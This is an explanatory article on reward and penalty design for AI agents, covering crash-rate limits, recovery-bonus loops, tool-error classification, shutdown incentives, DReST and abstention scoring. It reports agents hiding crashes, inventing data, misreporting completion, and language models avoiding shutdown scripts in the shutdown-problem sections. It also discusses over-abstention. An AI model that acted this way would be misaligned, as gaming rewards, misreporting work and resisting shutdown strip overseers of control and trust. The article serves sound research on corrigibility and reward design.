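It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a designer ranks four episodes from best to worst: immediate success, success after three failures, quitting after five failures, and an immediate crash. The table shows their returns when quitting and crashing carry the same penalty.

| Penalties | Immediate success | Success after three failures | Quitting after five failures | Immediate crash | Coefficient |
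|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, H = 2 | 1 | 0.7 | −2.5 | −2 | 0.67 |
| Flat, 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.67 |
| Flat, 1 | 1 | −2 | −6 | −1 | 0.33 |

The first two schemes have the same coefficient, even though the careful policy is best under the first and the risky policy is best under the second. Comparing single episodes doesn't reveal this difference because it leaves out how often each episode occurs. The coefficient can also compare probability distributions over episodes, so the designer could add the careful and risky policies to the ranking.

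In a study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose reward functions that led to good policies 41 per cent more often when they had access to the coefficient, and 82 per cent of them preferred having it. The study was small and used a single simple test task. Muslimani and colleagues present their measure as an extension of the earlier checks, which could detect whether a reward function was misaligned but not by how much.

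### The acceptable failure rate

A reward function can rank success above inaction and inaction above a crash, yet encourage far too much risk. In another of Knox's examples, the returns are 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car.

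To find the highest crash rate a reward function accepts, Knox and colleagues solve

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

for p, the success rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. With returns of 10, 0 and −50, p is 5/6, so the function accepts one crash in every six drives.

They then convert this into a distance that people can compare with real drivers:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip.

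The first term in the brackets is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. In the example, the car completes five trips and half of a sixth, so with 10 km trips it may crash once every 55 km.

None of the nine reward functions required driving safer than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Seven scored a guaranteed crash above staying parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a car could crash 4,666 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the crash risk for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

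For an agent that either succeeds or crashes on a single attempt, with a penalty of K for not acting, the acceptable crash probability is

(1 + K)/(1 + H).

If stalling carries no penalty and H = 2, the agent should accept a crash probability of up to one third. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would require H = 999. If the only way not to act is to quit, and quitting carries the same penalty as crashing, then K = H and the acceptable probability is 1. No halting penalty would then make quitting better than an attempt with some chance of success.

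The designer also needs to check what the training code does with large penalties. Knox warns about a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If staying parked earns 0, driving has a higher expected reward only when the chance of a collision is below about one in a million. If the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, that threshold rises to one half.

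One objection to such demanding penalties is that an untrained agent may learn never to move, because its driving is still too dangerous. Knox and colleagues reply that the right balance for learning changes as the agent improves, while the risk people will accept on the road stays the same. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy or gradually raising the collision penalty to its full size. Either way, the final penalty still reflects the acceptable risk.

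### Tuning by trial and error

Designers seldom derive penalties this way. Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen the rewards in eight of the driving papers. In all eight cases they had used trial and error, training an agent, looking at its behaviour, adjusting the reward and training again. In a later survey reported by Knox, 92 per cent of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

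Knox and colleagues argue that this fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Longer training may then expose faults that short test runs did not, and comparisons between algorithms will favour the one used for tuning. Knox's slides report supporting experiments in which the reward functions that worked best in one learning set-up could be inferior in another.

Trial and error catches the most obvious faults, which may explain why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They advise defining good performance first, without reference to any algorithm, and keeping that definition separate from any temporary rewards that only help learning. A designer could then choose H based on the acceptable crash rate and tune only the temporary rewards.

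### Paying for recovery

Since agents often fail to retry, a designer may want to reward recovery. Suppose a failed tool call carries a penalty of c and the next valid call earns a bonus of b. An agent that fails on purpose and then recovers gains b − c, and it can repeat this every two turns. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.3, each cycle adds 0.2. Five cycles earn as much as completing the task, and a limit of 100 turns allows fifty cycles, for a total of 10.

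Without discounting or a time limit, the gain from cycling has no upper bound, so it can exceed any finite reward for success. Moderate discounting does not solve the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, endless cycling is worth about 9.9, compared with 1 for an immediate success. Cycling is worth less than immediate success only once the factor drops to about 0.9, where cycling is worth 0.89.

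If b equals c, a failure and its repair cancel out, as they would under potential-based shaping. If b is smaller than c, the cycle has a net penalty of c − b, and the agent still has a reason to repair a failure once it has happened. But the designer must count every reward the agent can collect during the cycle, because a small bonus per step could make the total positive again.

Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle fell into such a loop, riding in circles to collect reward for progress. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found the same problem when people trained agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. They called a repeatable loop with positive total reward a *positive circuit*.

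People tend to give more reward than punishment, even to agents that perform badly. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, and the other gave equal amounts. In a new experiment, 42 people taught a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 cells. The researchers modelled each person's rewards and found that 35 of the 42 models contained at least one route that returned to its starting cell with a net gain. An agent that maximised the undiscounted return in any of those 35 models would never reach the goal.

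Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward overall still created a positive circuit, because one rewarding loop is enough.

In the mountain car task, Knox and Stone trained agents on 19 such models of human reward. All 19 ended with the worst possible performance without discounting, and 18 did with a discount factor of 0.99. These agents collected more reward per episode than agents trained with strong discounting, but performed the task worse.

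Making all rewards negative would remove the loops, but Knox and Stone rejected this because it works only if every ending is a success. Instead, they sent the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that reaching the goal no longer stopped it from collecting reward. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 then learned the grid task well. For a penalty scheme with distinct episodes, keeping b below c or giving the recovery bonus only once is simpler.

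Knox and colleagues suggest testing for a loophole in observed behaviour by making the smallest change that removes the unwanted part and comparing the returns. Here, an episode with one deliberate failure, a repair and a success returns 1.2, while the same episode without the failure and repair returns 1.

### Failures recorded as the wrong kind

All these calculations assume that the software assigns each failure to the right category. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish four kinds of tool error:

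| Kind | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Dropped connection | Repeat the call, if repeating it is safe |
| Fixable | A required value is empty | Correct the value and call again |
| Unrecoverable | Permission denied | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | Missing file | Depends on the context |

Assigning the same c to all four would treat a permission error as retryable, although repeating the call is futile.

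Software cannot always tell retryable failures from halting ones. Woo and colleagues wrote rules that classified errors by their wording and added advice to the conversation, such as to retry or to stop. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the rules gave the right advice for 29.8 per cent of explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9 per cent, and no advice for the rest. Success on tasks with explicit errors still rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Advice from software that knew the exact kind of each error raised success by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points, respectively. The experiments did not involve training, but similar rules for setting penalties would also miss or misclassify errors.

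Even among retryable failures, the error message can affect the chance of recovery. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) examined 96 runs in which coding agents built web pages from design files. The agents recovered from 415 of 590 errors (70.3 per cent). They corrected all 11 build errors, 30 of 33 syntax errors and 6 of 7 type errors, which a compiler or similar tool usually reports precisely. They recovered from only 1 of 6 configuration errors, where the messages were ambiguous.

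Gupta and Chandwani attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback. However, they did not test different messages for the same error, and syntax errors may be easier to fix. The configuration figure is based on six cases, and a language model extracted all the errors from the transcripts. If their explanation is right, a clearer message could reduce retries without changing c.

Timeouts are harder to classify because they don't show whether the agent's action took effect. When a payment request times out, the request may have been lost, in which case retrying is harmless. But if the payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, retrying charges the customer twice.

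In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured such duplicates in 25,930 episodes with simulated services for tasks such as billing and email. When a check could immediately reveal what had happened, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, a check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of episodes. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of all episodes with a duplicate.

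A reward based on task success does not count the harm from duplicate payments. Li makes this point about several studies of recovery. Suppose a third of timeouts occur after the payment has gone through, and checking before a retry lowers the return by 0.1. Without a penalty for duplicates, retrying without checking has the higher return. Checking first is better only when the penalty exceeds 0.3.

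Such a penalty cannot help when the first request is still on its way. Li proves that, if the delay has no known limit, an agent that relies on checks and always completes the task after a lost request will duplicate the action when the original arrives late enough. The remedy is to have the tool accept an *idempotency key*, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, so that the second copy has no effect. When every action that changed something accepted such a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent.

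### When the agent can change the record

An agent may also influence how the software records a failure. Suppose a coding agent's risky command sometimes wipes a database. If the agent runs the command inside a script that catches every error and prints an ordinary error message, the training software may record a retryable failure. With c = 0.1 and H = 2, this changes the best policy:

| Record of a crash | Value of risky | Value of careful |
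|---|---|---|
| Halting failure | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Retryable failure, but the episode ends | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Retryable failure, and the episode goes on | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In the last case, the agent makes two attempts on average and causes 0.2 crashes per episode, more than the 1/6 it would cause if each crash ended the episode. Each hidden crash reduces the agent's penalty by H − c, or 1.9, and lets it continue with a policy worth 0.90, for a total gain of 2.8. Raising the halting penalty therefore also increases the gain from hiding a crash, which would be 10.8 at H = 10.

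Agents sometimes misrepresent failures even without such training. In one test, Woo and colleagues asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the added advice, the agent wrote a result file with invented data in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. With the advice, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote the file. If a reward depended only on whether the file existed, inventing the data would earn +1 instead of the −2 for quitting.

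The penalty should therefore depend on evidence that the agent cannot edit. Li's grader uses a ledger of the actions each service carried out rather than the agent's claim of success. It also counts a double charge even if the agent later refunds it.

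## When stopping is the right action

A halting penalty applies to every episode that ends without success, unless the designer makes exceptions. But stopping can be the right action, such as when an overseer orders a coding agent to stop before it changes the wrong database, or when an agent admits that it doesn't know an answer. If the software scores these stops like crashes, training discourages them too.

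### The incentive to prevent a stop

Suppose overseers would stop the agent before its first action with probability s, and the software scores that stop as −H. If nobody stops the agent, it continues with a value of V. Its expected return is then

(1 − s)V − sH.

If the agent can make sure that no stop happens, its expected return is V. Preventing the stop is therefore worth

V − [(1 − s)V − sH] = s(V + H).

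In the running example with c = 0.1, the careful policy has a value of 0.6. If s is 0.2, preventing the stop is worth 0.32 at H = 1 and 1.12 at H = 5. The second figure is more than the reward for completing the task.

The designer can exempt ordered stops from the penalty and keep H for crashes. This reduces the agent's incentive to prevent a stop but does not eliminate it. Preventing a stop is then worth sV, or 0.12, because a stopped agent still loses the success it could have earned.

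An agent can also avoid stops without interfering with anyone, simply by finishing sooner. Suppose overseers stop it with probability 0.05 before each turn, with c = 0.1 and a crash penalty of 2. The careful policy takes more turns, so it is more exposed to stops:

| Score for an ordered stop | Careful | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| −2, the same as a crash | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| The value of continuing | 0.60 | 0.43 |

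When an ordered stop counts as a crash, the best policy is to rush and risk a real crash.

### When the agent can act on the incentive

The incentive to interfere matters only if the agent can lower s by an action that gains more reward than it loses. In the terms of *The Shutdown Problem*, the agent needs the means as well as the motive. Thornley argues that withholding the means would be difficult and would make the agent less useful, because the tools it needs for its work, such as web access and text channels to people, could also help it resist a stop.

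Whether an agent learns to resist shutdown also depends on the learning algorithm. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong proposed using algorithms, such as Q-learning, that never reward an agent for avoiding an interruption. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a later gridworld test in which Rainbow, a value-learning method, allowed the shutdown and A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy does not work with policy-gradient methods, which are the usual choice for language models.

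Some language models have kept working when they were due to be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 avoided it in 2 per cent of runs, GPT-5 in 0 per cent and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models, so unclear instructions may account for much of it. None of these experiments varied a penalty for halting, so they provide no evidence on whether such a penalty makes resistance more likely.

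Thorstad also objects that an order to stop carries information. Preventing a stop matters only when overseers would have ordered one, so V should be the value of continuing in those cases. If overseers step in when something is going badly wrong, V may be negative, and an agent that understands this would rather stop.

A penalty on ordered stops weakens this effect. The agent prefers to stop only if V is below −H, so the threshold is 0 with no penalty and −5 with H = 5. The effect also depends on what the reward measures. If the reward depends only on passing tests, deleting the wrong database doesn't lower V.

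### Scoring a stop at the value of continuing

If the software scores an ordered stop at V instead of −H, preventing the stop is worth s(V − V) = 0, however likely the stop is. This is the idea behind *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. It adds a correction term, recalculated for each situation, that keeps the expected value of being stopped equal to that of carrying on.

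Treating a stop as a truncation has much the same effect, because the algorithm then uses its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. This fixed the problem in robots that had learned to avoid emergency stops above all else. Group-relative training has no such estimate.

The correction has to be accurate in every state. When continuing is worth 0.6 and the probability of a stop is s = 0.2, an agent whose software scores a stop at 0.5 still gains 0.02 by preventing it. If the score is 0.7, the agent gains 0.08 by making the stop certain. If the software instead scored every stop at 0.6, an agent in a hopeless state where quitting returns −2 would gain 2.6 by provoking its overseers into stopping it. Thornley and colleagues raise a similar objection to proposals that give an agent the goal of being shut down, since the agent might behave badly on purpose to bring that about.

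Even a perfect correction has a drawback, which Thornley and colleagues take from a 2015 paper by Soares and others. The agent acts as if a stop were impossible, so it has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.01 to the return but disables the stop button as a side effect. The agent takes the shortcut, because losing the button does not lower its return.

### Rewarding varied episode lengths

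A single fixed score for stopping cannot remove the incentive either. Suppose a short episode has a return of 0.6 and two longer ones have returns of 0.6 and 0.7. The agent is indifferent between the short episode and the first longer one, but it prefers the second longer one to both. Changing the short episode's return doesn't help, because it can equal at most one of the other two. Thornley proves this for any agent with *complete preferences*, meaning that between any two options, it either prefers one or is so evenly balanced that the slightest improvement to either would make the agent prefer that one.

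His proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between episodes of the same length. Such an agent picks the best available episode of each length, but chooses between lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues train for this with DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories). The agent plays a series of episodes in the same environment, and in the i-th episode a coin of value v earns

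λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here N is the number of earlier episodes in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The fraction (i − 1)/k is the number of times each length would have occurred so far if the agent had used them all equally. The agent earns less for a length it has used more often than that and more for one it has used less often. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the factor after four short episodes in a row is 0.81 for another short episode and 1.23 for a long one.

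The agent cannot tell which episode of the series it is in, so it cannot alternate between lengths. In a series of two episodes, an agent that always picks the same length and collects everything available earns 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. If it instead picks lengths at random with equal probability, the second factor is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05, and the total averages 2.00. Dividing by m stops the longer episode from being worth more because it offers more coins. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policies under this reward choose every length equally often and collect as much as possible at each.

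### DReST in gridworlds and language models

In the main test, an episode ended after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The agent had time to collect a coin worth 2 in a short episode or one worth 3 in a long episode. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, using a simple policy-gradient method and a discount factor of 0.95.

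*Neutrality* is 1 if the agent chooses both lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects given the length it has chosen. Agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents trained with the ordinary reward averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and they nearly always pressed the button.

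In practice a designer may not know m, so the researchers left it out of another test, which had no discounting. One length offered a coin worth 1, and the other offered a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. At a neutrality of 0.5, the agent chooses the rarer length about 11 per cent of the time.

All these rewards are positive or zero, so combining DReST with failure penalties would need care. Multiplying a return of −2 by 0.81 gives −1.62, so an agent that keeps failing would do better by repeating the same length. The designer would also have to define length by when a shutdown happens, because if length meant the number of turns, an agent in the running example could get more reward by varying how many attempts it takes to finish.

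Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses lengths at random in training would not also resist shutdown at random, because a real attempt to resist only changes the probabilities of different lengths and usually requires giving something up. Suppose an agent can give up 0.05 of reward to lower the chance of a stop from 0.2 to 0.1, where a stop returns 0 and continuing returns 0.6.

| | Return if stopped | Return if not stopped | Average return |
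|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseers alone | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Pay to make a stop less likely | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

An agent that maximises its average return will give up some reward to resist shutdown if this raises the average. An agent that compares only episodes of the same length will not, because resisting lowers its return in both short and long episodes. Resisting would be like tossing a coin to make a decision and then spending money to bias the coin. The argument also makes assumptions about how advanced agents choose, and it assumes that resisting always requires giving up some reward. The researchers call it somewhat speculative.

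*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In gridworlds that the agents had not seen in training, DReST agents were 11 per cent more useful than ordinary ones when trained with PPO and 18 per cent when trained with A2C. The team suspects that choosing at random helped prevent overfitting.

Each training question offered the language models a better and a worse short run, and a better and a worse long run. After training, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct split their choices almost evenly between the better short run and the better long run.

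The team then tested the models on choices like the one in the table, where paying to influence the shutdown raised the average score but lowered the score at every length. Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Training had included no such choices, so the models had generalised to some extent. But they still gave substantial probability to paying, and they were choosing from written options rather than operating tools. Llama also became less likely to influence the shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

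Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance, since an agent can often do more good in a longer run. In the main gridworld, an agent that chooses both lengths equally often collects 2.5 on average, while one that always presses the button collects 3. If the long episode offered 100 instead, the averages would be 51 and 100. Thornley and colleagues report a small "shutdownability tax", but this refers to the extra training needed, and their measure of usefulness leaves out the coins an agent forgoes by choosing a short episode. They argue that neutral agents could still be useful in the ordinary sense outside such simple settings, but the experiments have not tested this.

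### Abstaining instead of guessing

An agent may also choose to stop because it estimates that its chance of success is low. The designer can penalise quitting less than failing by giving it its own penalty, K, below H. The agent then wastes fewer attempts on impossible tasks, but it also abandons more tasks that it could have finished. In the earlier example of a task that is impossible with probability 0.5, the agent should quit after six failures when K is 1 and after one failure when K is 0. Quitting after one failure means abandoning four out of five of the solvable tasks.

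The choice is simpler when a question can be answered only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models guess partly because most tests score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose to state a confidence threshold t with each question. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering is worth

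p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. An answer that is correct with probability 0.8 is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one that is correct with probability 0.7 is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects to 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

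This is the earlier formula for the acceptable crash probability, (1 + K)/(1 + H), with K = 0 and H = t/(1 − t). The acceptable probability of a wrong answer is therefore 1 − t.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another form of the same rule, with rewards of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These are Kalai and colleagues' scores multiplied by 1 − t, so the best choice is the same. The advantages are also the same in group-relative training that divides by the standard deviation.

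Group-relative training also applies the threshold within each group. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when the fraction of given answers that are correct is below t. With t = 0.5, a group of two correct answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions has a mean reward of −0.125, so training makes abstaining more likely.

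### Training with three reward levels

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. They compared it with a two-level reward that gave −1 for abstaining as well. This is a rare direct comparison of graded and flat penalties with the same training algorithm, GRPO, although both kinds of failure here end the episode. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, in per cent:

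| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two levels | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three levels | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with retrieved documents | Two levels | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with retrieved documents | Three levels | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Two levels | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Three levels | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
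| Llama3.1-8B with retrieved documents | Two levels | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B with retrieved documents | Three levels | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The models almost stopped abstaining under the flat penalty. Under the graded penalty, they gave far fewer wrong answers, but their share of correct answers was also 6 to 10 percentage points lower.

Wei and colleagues say that the models did not become overcautious, and the averages support this claim. For every 100 additional abstentions, the models lost between 12 and 22 correct answers and avoided 78 to 88 wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.5, abstaining is worthwhile if fewer than half of the withheld answers would have been correct. The models may still have withheld answers they knew on individual questions, which the averages would not show.

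On the hardest question set, MuSiQue, the models abstained too little. Without documents, Qwen abstained on 91 per cent of the questions, answered 3.6 per cent correctly and got 5.3 per cent wrong. About 40 per cent of its answers were correct, so it would have scored higher by never answering. Llama also scored below zero on this set, with and without documents.

A higher threshold increases the risk that the model abstains too often during training. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9, so a model that is right half the time averages −4 for answering and gets 0 for abstaining. It may learn to abstain on everything before its answers can improve. A group in which every attempt abstains produces no update, so it cannot move the model back toward answering.

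The rule also assumes that the model can judge its own chance of being right and will act on that judgement. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, with no stated threshold, Google's Gemma 27B was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 39 per cent. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, with each extra percentage point of confidence offsetting only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for such mismatches by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across several thresholds.
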